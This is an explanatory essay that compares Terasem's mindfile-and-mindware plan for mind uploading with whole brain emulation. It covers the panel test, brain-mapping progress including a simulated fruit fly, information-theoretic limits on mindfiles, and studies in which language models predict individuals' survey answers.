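# Terasem's mindfiles compared with whole brain emulation

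## What is a mindfile, and how would Terasem turn it into a mind?

Mind uploading is the proposal to continue a particular person as a computer program that would think, remember and decide as that person did, possibly long after the person's death. Nobody has done it. Under one proposal, whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells and connections. Another approach is to copy a person's behaviour, meaning what they say, write, photograph, recall aloud and answer on questionnaires. This needs no scanner, and anyone with a phone can begin today. It is not known whether behaviour holds enough information about a person to rebuild one.

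Terasem has pursued the behavioural route since the early 2000s. It is a group of three American organisations that Martine Rothblatt founded with her wife, Bina. Martine Rothblatt is a lawyer and entrepreneur who created the satellite radio service SiriusXM and founded the drug company United Therapeutics, which she chairs. The three organisations are an educational charity, a research foundation and a religious body called Terasem Movement Transreligion, which publishes the movement's journal.

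Rothblatt laid out the plan in a 2012 paper, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, using Terasem's own terms. A mindfile is a digital collection of one person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. Mindware is future software that would read a mindfile and run as a mind fitted to it. The resulting mind is called a mindclone.

### Collecting the file

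People build their mindfiles on free websites. In 2012 Terasem had two, CyBeRev (short for "cybernetic beingness revival") and LifeNaut. Users upload video, photographs, sound recordings and documents, and tag them with the seven categories in the definition of a mindfile, from mannerisms to values. A clip of someone telling a joke at dinner might go under mannerisms, and a diary entry about a funeral under recollections or feelings. Users also weight the material by importance, so that later software could favour what they thought was central.

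These uploads are uneven because people photograph holidays but seldom write down what they take for granted. Questionnaires fill some of the gaps. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and for three decades a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, compiled inventories of more than 100,000 statements for the project. Respondents rate each statement on two scales, which run from −5 to +5 in Rothblatt's 2012 description.

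Bainbridge took many of the statements from other people's answers to open questions. *New Mindfile Questionnaires at LifeNaut* (Stevenson and Bainbridge, 2024) traces one set to Survey2000, an early online survey by the National Geographic Society, which asked people to predict how the world would change over the next century. Nearly 20,000 replied, and Bainbridge's team merged similar ideas into 2,000 one-sentence predictions. Another set, about personal experiences, came mostly from 1,025 members of a multinational religious group, who described such things as what they had done the day before and what had recently made them unhappy. Because the statements come from many strangers, they include topics that a respondent would never have thought to write about unprompted.

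The double rating separates two judgments that a single score would combine. For a prediction, the respondent rates how likely it is and how good it would be. For a personal quality, the respondent rates how good it is and how much of it they have. Someone who rates patience as very good but their own patience as low has recorded both a value and a view of their own character, and a mindclone would need both.

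The cost is time. At ten seconds a statement, 100,000 statements would take about 280 hours.

### Mindware

Software called mindware would turn the mindfile into a mind. In Rothblatt's 2012 account, mindware starts as a general model of the human mind. The software adjusts that model until it fits the mindfile, then adds the person's own recollections and beliefs. The general model would supply what people have in common, and the mindfile would supply what sets one person apart. Rothblatt's argument that a mindfile is sufficient depends on this division.

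In an earlier article, based on a lecture of July 2007, Rothblatt (2008) broke the fitting into stages. A candidate version of mindware takes in one person's mindfile, which that person must have deposited with informed consent. It extracts "consciousness settings", Rothblatt's term for the parameter values that would make the general model handle information as this person does. The tuned program then merges with the original file so that it also has the person's memories. Next, the developers look for signs of autonomy. If they find none, they revise the mindware and try again. Otherwise, they attend to the program's needs, such as access to communication and information, and prepare it for testing.

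Nearly all the difficulty is in extracting the settings. A diary entry or a rating of +4 is evidence about a person's dispositions, and the software would have to infer from thousands of such items what kind of mind produced them. Small parts of this task had precedents. Stevenson and Bainbridge point to a 1983 prototype by Janet Kolodner that simulated the memories two US secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, had of particular events, though it was far from a general model of a mind.

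Terasem's operation in 2011 was also modest. It had two chatbots that looked up their replies in a database, and each website had about 500 participants. A look-up program can return what a person once said about their mother, but it has no settings in Rothblatt's sense, so it can't work out what the person would say about a subject that the file leaves out.

The project's best-known demonstration is BINA48, a robotic head and shoulders modelled on Bina Rothblatt and released in 2010. Bruce Duncan, who runs the Terasem foundation in Vermont that keeps the robot, told the arts magazine Art Publika that he made the underlying mindfile by interviewing her about her life. Hanson Robotics, which built the head, says there were 100 hours of source material. According to the Talking Galleries speaker profile *Bina48*, transcripts of video interviews also went into the database, and the robot's software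 now includes a large language model. The journalist Jon Ronson interviewed the robot before that addition and got a good deal of babble, with some moments of clarity. Duncan told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that immortality was still a long way off and compared BINA48 to an early airplane or car.

### The panel test

Rothblatt (2008) presents this as an experiment. The hypothesis is that suitable mindware can regenerate a person's consciousness by processing stored reflections of it, and the null hypothesis is that it cannot. To make the claim measurable, Rothblatt defines a person's consciousness as their characteristic pattern of thought and emotion, which also covers what they perceive and remember. Rothblatt would have psychologists judge whether that pattern has recurred, because society already relies on them to determine people's mental states.

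In the 2012 design, psychologists interview the mindclone over a year and compare it with the mindfile. If they agree that the two show the same person's consciousness, the null hypothesis is rejected.

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if it passes for any human being. Rothblatt's psychologists know from the start that they are talking to software, and the mindclone has to match one named individual over a year of conversation. The panel test is more demanding than Turing's in those respects, but without blinding, the psychologists' beliefs and hopes can bias their judgment. A psychologist might discount good answers because they think software minds are impossible, or excuse bad ones because they hope to meet the dead person again.

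The 2008 version of the test was in some ways tighter. Two psychologists would separately interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and two psychologists would later do the same with the software. The teams would then compare their session notes, and the software would count as having the same consciousness if both agreed on this with a probability above 80 percent. Rothblatt also suggested adding standard psychological scales to make the verdict partly quantitative.

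The 80 percent figure is weakly supported. Rothblatt took it from a questionnaire on self-consciousness, which measures how much people attend to their own feelings and to the impression they make. When the same people filled it in twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on the private scale and 0.84 on the public one. Rothblatt read this as a probability of about 0.8 that a person will get the same score again. But this kind of correlation measures how well people keep their order within a group from one sitting to the next, not the chance that one person's score repeats, let alone how sure two psychologists should be that they have met the same person twice.

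The 2008 version of the test had an independent standard, because one team would have interviewed the original person. The 2012 version uses the mindfile instead. This makes the test usable for people who have died, but the panel then grades the mindclone against the same record the mindware used to build it, which limits what a favourable verdict could prove.

Rothblatt herself lists several deficiencies in the 2012 paper's design. It sets no fixed period and doesn't specify the number of judges or their qualifications, though the 2008 version specified two teams of two. The new mind also gives no consent. The person who deposited the file has agreed to the experiment, but if it works, the subject of a year of psychological interviews is the new mind, which is arguably someone else.

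The experiment can succeed but has no clear way to fail, because Terasem sets no date or number of attempts after which it would concede. Developers send unsuccessful mindware back for revision, so a failure counts against that version of the software and not against the hypothesis. The panel is also left open, so an experimenter could wait and choose sympathetic judges. Terasem could easily repair both faults on paper by fixing the panel and a stopping rule in advance. The consent problem is harder, because nobody can ask the mindclone for consent before it exists.

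### Where the project stands

Terasem is still collecting material for mindfiles. In 2024 its developers finished merging CyBeRev into LifeNaut, and that September the combined site added new questionnaires. Four are based on Bainbridge's inventories and have 500 statements each, covering predictions for the year 2100, beliefs about the present, personal experiences, and qualities of the self. Together they have 2,000 statements, compared with more than 100,000 in the earlier collection. Two more questionnaires, of 120 and 486 items, measure the "Big Five", the personality dimensions that psychologists use most widely, and there is a short test of gratitude. Someone who completed the four inventories and both personality tests would leave about 4,600 ratings.

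The redesign revealed a problem with the older data. Stevenson and Bainbridge describe the CyBeRev scales as running from −4 to +4 with no zero (not the −5 to +5 of Rothblatt's paper). The site displayed the scales as a grid of 64 squares, one for each pair of ratings. They found the stored answers bunched in the corners. Many users had treated the grid as though it had four squares, or sixteen, which Stevenson and Bainbridge attribute to decision fatigue. Such answers show which way a person leaned on each statement, but much less about how strongly. LifeNaut now shows the two questions separately, each with nine options including a neutral one. The developers have yet to test whether this makes the answers more accurate.

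As a stopgap for the missing mindware, Stevenson and Bainbridge also suggest copying some of a respondent's answers, such as the predictions the person rated extremely positive, into a text file and loading it into a chatbot. They experimented with ChatGPT-4 to see how it summarised the predictions and handled creative questions about them. They write that chatbots are "becoming a reasonable means for emulating the person documented in a mindfile", though they add that the idea needs much serious research. They report no comparison of the chatbot's answers with the respondent's own, which would be needed to judge how well it emulates the person.

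Ruben Novoa is an Argentine neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem Movement Transreligion. In *Mindfile and Mindware*, Novoa (2025) estimates from his own experience that twenty minutes a day for about five years makes a strong mindfile. That is about 600 hours, six times the material behind BINA48. He recommends a daily diary, all of Bainbridge's questionnaires, contributions from friends and family, and short clips of everyday moods and gestures, which he thinks are far more useful than holiday footage. He leaves it to each person whether to include painful experiences, but warns that omitting them might distort the reconstructed personality.

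Novoa says that true mindware, the other half of the plan, does not exist. The publisher's description of *Virtually Human*, Rothblatt's 2014 book for general readers, said that special software could "soon" make a mindfile conscious. Eleven years later, Novoa suggested only possible early steps towards mindware, such as joining a large language model to the program ACT-R. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University to model human thinking in explicit steps, and researchers have compared its workings with brain scans. It could perhaps serve as the general model of a mind that Rothblatt's plan calls for.

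So nobody could have run the panel test, because there has been no mindclone to interview. Consistent with this, the contents list of Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, from the first volume to 2026, includes mock trials over the legal rights of a conscious computer and many articles on personhood, but no title that reports a panel's verdict. The journal's latest issue (2026) includes an article by Bainbridge with a section on creating new questionnaires.

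## What would whole brain emulation copy instead?

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain, which produces the behaviour a mindfile records. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what this would take in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report known as the roadmap. It followed a workshop at Oxford University in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Researchers in the field still use the report's definitions.

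### Simulation and emulation

In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A programmer who rewrites an old arcade game to look and play the same on a modern computer has simulated it. An emulator recreates the old machine's processor and memory, so it can run the original game and any other program written for that machine. It leaves out the currents in the machine's circuits, because they make no difference to what the programs do.

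A footnote in the roadmap puts the distinction in symbols. A system S has a state x(t) at time t, which for a brain might be the condition of every cell. One rule, f, takes the current inputs I and the current state and gives the next state. Another rule, g, turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The model, T, has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

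T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs. It must also start from nearly the same state, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, and stay close to the original, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁. The condition on the states makes the footnote stricter than the roadmap's main text, which requires only that a simulation's results match. T emulates S if it also satisfies F = f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without the requirement that F = f, a model with the wrong internal workings could still pass if G were chosen to turn its states into the right outputs.

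No model of a brain could strictly meet even the first definition. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until two systems no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model would then do only what the original brain might have done.

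*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) classes a language model trained on a person's diary, which is close to a mindfile, as a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learns patterns in the text without capturing how the brain that wrote it works. If someone asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

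The chatbot that Stevenson and Bainbridge loaded with questionnaire answers is a simulation in this sense. A mindclone is harder to classify, because whether something counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail considered. If mindware reproduced a person's actual mental processes, it would emulate that person at a coarse, psychological level. But a mindfile mostly records outputs, so the developers would have to infer F from what the person said and did.

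### From a brain to a running model

Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals or by freezing, then cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope images each slice at about 5 nanometres per pixel. The resulting resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres is fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which are around 50 nanometres across.

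Scanning a human brain this way would produce more than 10²¹ image points. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a thousand microscopes, each with a thousand electron beams, could finish in under four years if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution. In 2008, they estimated that such microscopes were about a decade away.

Next, software lines up the images, traces each cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where cells signal to one another. At the time of the roadmap, people did most of the tracing by hand, which took one to two hours per cubic micrometre.

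The software also has to estimate how the traced parts behave. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but a working model also needs the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how readily each cell fires. The images contain some clues. For example, synapses with a thick, dense layer on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a thin layer appear to be inhibitory. In 2008, one of the main open problems was whether images can also reveal a synapse's strength.

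Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment. The model also needs surroundings and a simulated or robotic body, because people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days. Simulating convincing surroundings would take only a tiny share of the total computing power.

Under the roadmap's hypothesis, engineers need only a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. They could succeed without understanding how the whole brain produces thought or why the result was intelligent.

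The first scans would probably destroy the brain, since the microscope needs thin slices. Scanning a living brain from outside would mean imaging through some 15 centimetres of tissue without harming it, while the brain moved with every heartbeat (by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres in cats). Magnetic resonance imaging is the only outside method that might work in principle, but the drift of water molecules limits it to details of about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times too coarse. Tiny machines inside the brain might do better, though nobody can yet judge whether they are feasible.

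A person would therefore have to die before or during the scan, whereas someone who makes a mindfile can go on living and correct it. The scan would also miss the brain's activity at that moment, so the emulation would probably lack the person's most recent memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect older memories to survive, because people have recovered their memories and personalities after nearly drowning in cold water, which temporarily stopped their brain activity.

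### How much detail is enough?

Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that the brain's workings below some level of detail can be summarised without changing what happens above it. Computers have this property, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without tracking the electrons in the chip. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep altering large ones.

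A model of the brain might be able to leave out detail below the level of the synapse, because a simple rule for how each synapse affects signals could replace the chemistry inside it. If there is no level between single atoms and the whole brain below which detail can be left out, a model that omits the small parts will get the large ones wrong too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this would make whole brain emulation infeasible.

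*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven possible levels of detail, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. In an informal poll, the consensus among workshop participants was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. A level 4 model tracks individual neurons, their connections and when they fire. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each part of a cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals involved. Two participants thought a less detailed model might be enough, while two others thought early emulations might need to model the states and positions of proteins, at levels 8 and 9.

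The roadmap's estimates for a human brain at levels 4 and 5, all made in 2008, were as follows.

| 2008 estimate | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts to track | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁵ cell compartments, 10 variables each |
| Storage | 8,000 terabytes | 10,000 terabytes |
| Computing power (operations per second) | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |
| Year $1 million buys the storage | 2019 | 2019 |
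| Year $1 million buys the computing power | 2019 (supercomputer trend) or 2042 (ordinary computers) | 2033 or 2068 |

These are the years when the hardware would become affordable if computers kept improving at the same rate. They don't take into account when anyone could scan a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom still concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

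The hardware estimates have held up fairly well. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is between the roadmap's figures for levels 4 and 5. But the main obstacles have changed. In 2008, computing power and money for scanning seemed likely to hold back large models. By 2025, the main hardware limits were memory and the speed at which processors exchange data, and researchers were short of the biological measurements needed to set a model's parameters.

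### Brain maps since 2008

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, researchers have completely mapped the male fly's brain and central nervous system but cannot yet map a human brain. Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the central nervous system connects with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*.

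The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Projects under way in 2025 aimed to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

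The cost of mapping a mouse brain is falling quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traced cells by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better AI tracing had cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging by 2025.

Recording what the cells do is harder and may remain so. Researchers can slice and image dead tissue for as long as they like, but they have to record activity from a living animal. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best results were about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. For large brains, modellers will therefore have to infer how cells behave from their structure, a step the roadmap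 left open.

### A fly in a simulated body

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced a whole-animal result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a model that used only the fly's wiring, the strength of each connection, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. Eon left the 91 percent figure out of the technical account it published two days later.

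That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in a virtual world, such as a taste of sugar or dust on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Their activity steers separate controllers that move the legs. Other researchers had already trained these controllers to imitate a fly's walk. The virtual fly finds food, stops to groom itself and eats.

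Eon Systems also lists the model's limitations. The model includes little learning and leaves out hunger, hormones and most of the electrical variety of real neurons. Staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual system lights up on screen but has little effect on behaviour.

About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a paper in response, describing a project it had begun the previous December. The group had attached a model of the worm's 300-odd neurons to a simulated fly body. After training, the worm network made the fly walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a leading centre for fly mapping, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body this way might do the same (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering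 and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes brain emulation and is preparing an update of the roadmap, made a similar criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that the wiring model merely switches on movements already programmed into the body. In its view, a proper test would check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

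The worm experiment makes it hard to treat walking as evidence for Eon's brain model, but it doesn't show that the fly's wiring contributes nothing. The model's earlier results are better evidence, because it reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming before Eon gave it a body. A useful next experiment would scramble the connections, keep the body and controllers unchanged, and see which behaviours remain.

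Even a good result would describe flies in general. The roadmap suggests testing for an individual by training an animal, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation retains the training. That test would hardly work on Eon's model yet, because the model has so little capacity to learn.

### What neuroscientists expect

Testing for an individual's training assumes that a scan can capture memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this in autumn 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. Of those surveyed, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, which supports the basic idea of scanning a brain's structure.

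The neuroscientists largely accepted the idea behind emulation, but they agreed much less about the level of detail it would require. Most thought that reading a memory would require the types and positions of at least some individual biomolecules. This is arguably finer detail than levels 4 to 6, and electron microscopes capture little of it. Features at the scale of atoms or smaller were the only ones that a majority thought were safe to ignore.

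Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for the probability that a perfectly preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 percent if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, as they would for someone scanned after death with no earlier recordings. It rose to 62 percent if they had also recorded from that individual's brain cells.

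The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The worm's date suggests that a wiring map is not enough to make emulation quick, since researchers published the first one for that animal in 1986. The human date is much later than the roadmap's "before mid-century". The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, expects a human emulation sooner, in "likely a few decades".

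All the survey's figures need some caution because only 12 percent of the invited memory specialists and 7 percent of the larger group from computational neuroscience replied. On a related question, whether any memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few respondents held a view close to the median of near 40 percent.

### The two plans side by side

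Both plans combine a general model with data about one person. Terasem's mindware would supply a model of the human mind, which the mindfile would adjust to fit that person. An emulation would use general rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves, along with a scan showing how that person's neurons and synapses are arranged.

An emulation needs an enormous amount of data about one brain but little theory of how minds work. A mindfile is tiny by comparison, even after the 600 hours of work that Novoa recommends, so mindware would have to supply most of what makes a mind work. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a general trade-off in which coarser models need less data but far more understanding. Mindware would belong at or near level 1 of their list, where software represents mental functions directly. They entered question marks for the storage and computing power that level 1 would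 need.

Emulation still needs a theory of which details matter and how to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure. Both problems are unsolved, according to the 2025 report. But researchers can study them one cell type or one small animal at a time, whereas the theory Terasem lacks is about the whole mind.

| | Mindfile plan | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Recordings, writings and questionnaire answers | Detailed scan of a preserved brain |
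| Missing piece | Mindware | Human-scale scanning, and rules for inferring function from structure |
| Test | Psychologists interview the mindclone for a year | Compare the model's internal activity and behaviour with the original's |
| Present state | People are making mindfiles; no mindclone exists | Full wiring maps for worm and fly; fragments for mouse and human |

Carboncopies has classed re-creation from life-logs, the ongoing digital records of a person's life, as a separate route to the same goal. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that recordings of a life would be enough to rebuild a brain, but they think the recordings would be useful for checking an emulation. A mindfile would suit this purpose well because the engineers would not have used it to build the emulation.

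The roadmap orders its success criteria by level, and the two plans start at different levels. The lowest are an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2). Criterion 3 requires the model to produce basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. Criterion 4 requires it to behave and learn like a typical member of the species. To meet criterion 5, it must resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of that brain's memories and skills.

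Emulation would go through these stages in order, and it could visibly fail at any of them. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted this, and they borrowed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's principle that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its uncertain assumptions and design experiments to check them.

Terasem aims for something like the roadmap's level 6a, at which an emulation can fill a human social role. In the most demanding version, which the roadmap calls a "personalized Turing test", people who know the original person can't tell the software's answers from that person's. The panel test is similar, except that its psychologists know what they are talking to. Because Terasem skips the lower levels, it has no agreed way to measure partial progress before a mindclone exists.

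Terasem also hopes to reach 6b, where the software is conscious in the way the original person was, and 6c, where it is a continuation of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom included 6a, 6b and 6c for completeness but chose not to examine them, because all three are poorly understood and hard to test. They also left open whether meeting criteria 4 and 5 would be enough for an emulation to meet any of the three.

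## Could a mindfile hold enough information to rebuild a person?

When Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that recordings of a life would be enough to rebuild a brain, their reason was the number of degrees of freedom, the values in a system that can vary independently. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread over a connectivity matrix of 10²² elements, one for each possible link from one neuron to another. A recording of a whole lifetime holds less than 2×10¹⁴ bits, a figure they took from a 2006 paper by Gemmell, Bell and colleagues. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

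### Counting the bits

Engineers would have to know which 10¹⁴ of the 10²² possible connections exist, as well as the strength of each one. The recording has about two bits per connection, which sounds almost adequate for the strengths alone. The roadmap doesn't estimate how many bits it would take to specify the connections, so the following is only an illustration. Picking K items out of a much larger number N takes roughly K × log₂(eN/K) bits, where e is about 2.718. Here N/K is 10⁸, which gives about 28 bits per connection, or roughly 3×10¹⁵ bits in total. That is about 14 times the size of the recording, not counting the strengths.

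The calculation overstates the information needed because it assumes that all pairs of neurons are equally likely to connect, whereas real neurons mostly connect to others nearby. If each neuron had a thousand connections, drawn from only a million candidates, each connection would take about 11 bits to specify, and the total would still be nearly six times the size of the recording.

A mindfile is much smaller than a lifetime's recording. On the scales in Rothblatt's 2012 paper, each rating has 11 options, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. Two ratings for each of Bainbridge's 100,000 statements hold at most about 700,000 bits, or under 90 kilobytes. The 4,000 ratings in LifeNaut's four new inventories would fit into 2 kilobytes.

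Video takes up far more storage, but much of it records details like lighting and wallpaper. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). If someone spent all of Novoa's 600 hours talking, their speech would carry about 84 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Tone of voice and facial expression would add to this.

### Does a mindclone need the synapses?

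Rothblatt's 2012 paper discusses the same kind of mismatch, citing Gemmell and colleagues rather than the roadmap. She calls the objection "the right answer to the wrong question". In her view, mindware could produce a mind without copying a brain, just as aircraft fly without copying birds. It would have to reproduce a person's traits, expressions and remembered facts, which she argues are few.

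The analogy between aircraft and birds works well for general abilities, since software can already hold a conversation without copying anyone's brain. It works less well for a mindclone, which has to reproduce one particular person, because an aircraft only has to fly, not reproduce a particular bird with its own nest site and migration route.

Rothblatt's claim about remembered facts has better support. She relies on the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated in 1986 how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, to account for correct guesses. Landauer then divided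 the amount people retained by the time they spent learning it.

The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, which comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, over a lifetime. Merkle thinks this estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. A lifetime's recording could still hold many thousands of times that much.

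People could also express that much information in a lifetime. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people perform tasks as different as typing and memorising at about 10 bits per second. They counted only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses. Other researchers contest the figure. If it is roughly right, a person awake 16 hours a day for 80 years would produce about 1.7×10¹⁰ bits of behaviour, roughly ten times Landauer's total for memory. But people spend little of their time recounting memories, and a mindfile captures only part of what they say.

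| Quantity | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Which connections exist, if any two neurons can connect | 3×10¹⁵ |
| Recording of a lifetime (the roadmap's upper limit) | 2×10¹⁴ |
| Behaviour over 80 years, at 10 bits per second | 2×10¹⁰ |
| Lifetime memory, on Landauer's estimate | just over 10⁹ |
| Words in 600 hours of talk | 8×10⁷ |
| Answers to 100,000 Bainbridge statements | 7×10⁵ |

Rothblatt also argues that a limited stock of traits can combine in enough ways to make every person unique. The arithmetic is sound, since 21 traits that can each be low, medium or high give more than ten billion combinations, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

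But telling people apart is much easier than reproducing them. A fingerprint identifies its owner, though it reveals nothing about their sense of humour. A mindclone would have to respond as the person would in situations nobody had listed in advance. The amount of information that takes doesn't depend on the size of the world's population.

### Filling the gaps

The amount of uncertainty about a person that a mindfile has to remove is a better measure of how much it must contain than the number of synapses or the number of people. Let P be everything about a person that a mindclone must get right, G the general knowledge of people built into mindware, and F the mindfile. H(P | G) is the average number of bits needed to specify P to someone who already has G. H(P | F, G) is the average number still needed when they also have the mindfile. Terasem's plan works only if H(P | F, G) is close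 to zero.

There are two reasons to think H(P | G) is far smaller than 3×10¹⁵ bits. First, many synaptic settings may yield the same character. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant, so not all of its synapses need contribute to memory. Second, people have a lot in common. If a diary mentions a village school in the 1980s, a well-informed reader can infer much more about the writer's childhood than the diary states.

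However, anything a person never expressed, even indirectly, leaves no trace in the file. Suppose two women leave identical mindfiles, but only one of them remembers a childhood house fire, which she never mentioned. Mindware would have no basis for giving the memory to one and not the other. Better software would not solve this, because it cannot recover information about a person that is in neither the file nor the software's general knowledge.

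The software could guess at events the mindfile doesn't record, as a language model trained on a diary probably would. Psychologists who compared the mindclone with the mindfile would find nothing to contradict an invented event, such as a fire, so they could mistake a plausible guess for a memory.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about what records could recover. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding a person in software from records. He thinks it "not out of the question" that a superintelligent AI could recover much of a person this way, because the known structure of human beings limits the possibilities. With detailed information, the AI might in principle produce something close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles, in the same arrangement, as the parts of the original brain.

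But the records Chalmers describes include much that a mindfile lacks. He lists brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, writings, and the testimony of other people. When he discusses getting close to a functional isomorph, he gives extensive video and detailed brain images as his example of detailed information. Such images would supply some of the structure that is hardest to infer from behaviour, so his suggestion gives Terasem's plan only limited support.

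### Predicting individuals with language models

Researchers have begun to test a more modest version of Terasem's idea by giving a language model a few hours' worth of data about someone and asking it to predict answers that aren't in the data.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 adults in the United States. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and views on society. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a Big Five personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers and choices were.

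The researchers first used GPT-4o and later revised the study with Claude Opus 5.5. For each person, the model received demographic details, a short self-description, survey answers, an interview transcript, or the last two together. They removed the answers the model had to predict, along with survey questions that closely resembled the interview questions. The results for 150 survey questions were as follows.

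| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Matching 72.8 percent of answers sounds close to people's own consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer already matches 59.3 percent. The personal data closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two benchmarks. This is a substantial gain, and it shows that a few hours of material can reveal a good deal about someone's attitudes. (Park and three co-authors have stakes in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before anyone founded it.)

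The model relied heavily on general knowledge. The interviews contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being enrolled in school, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

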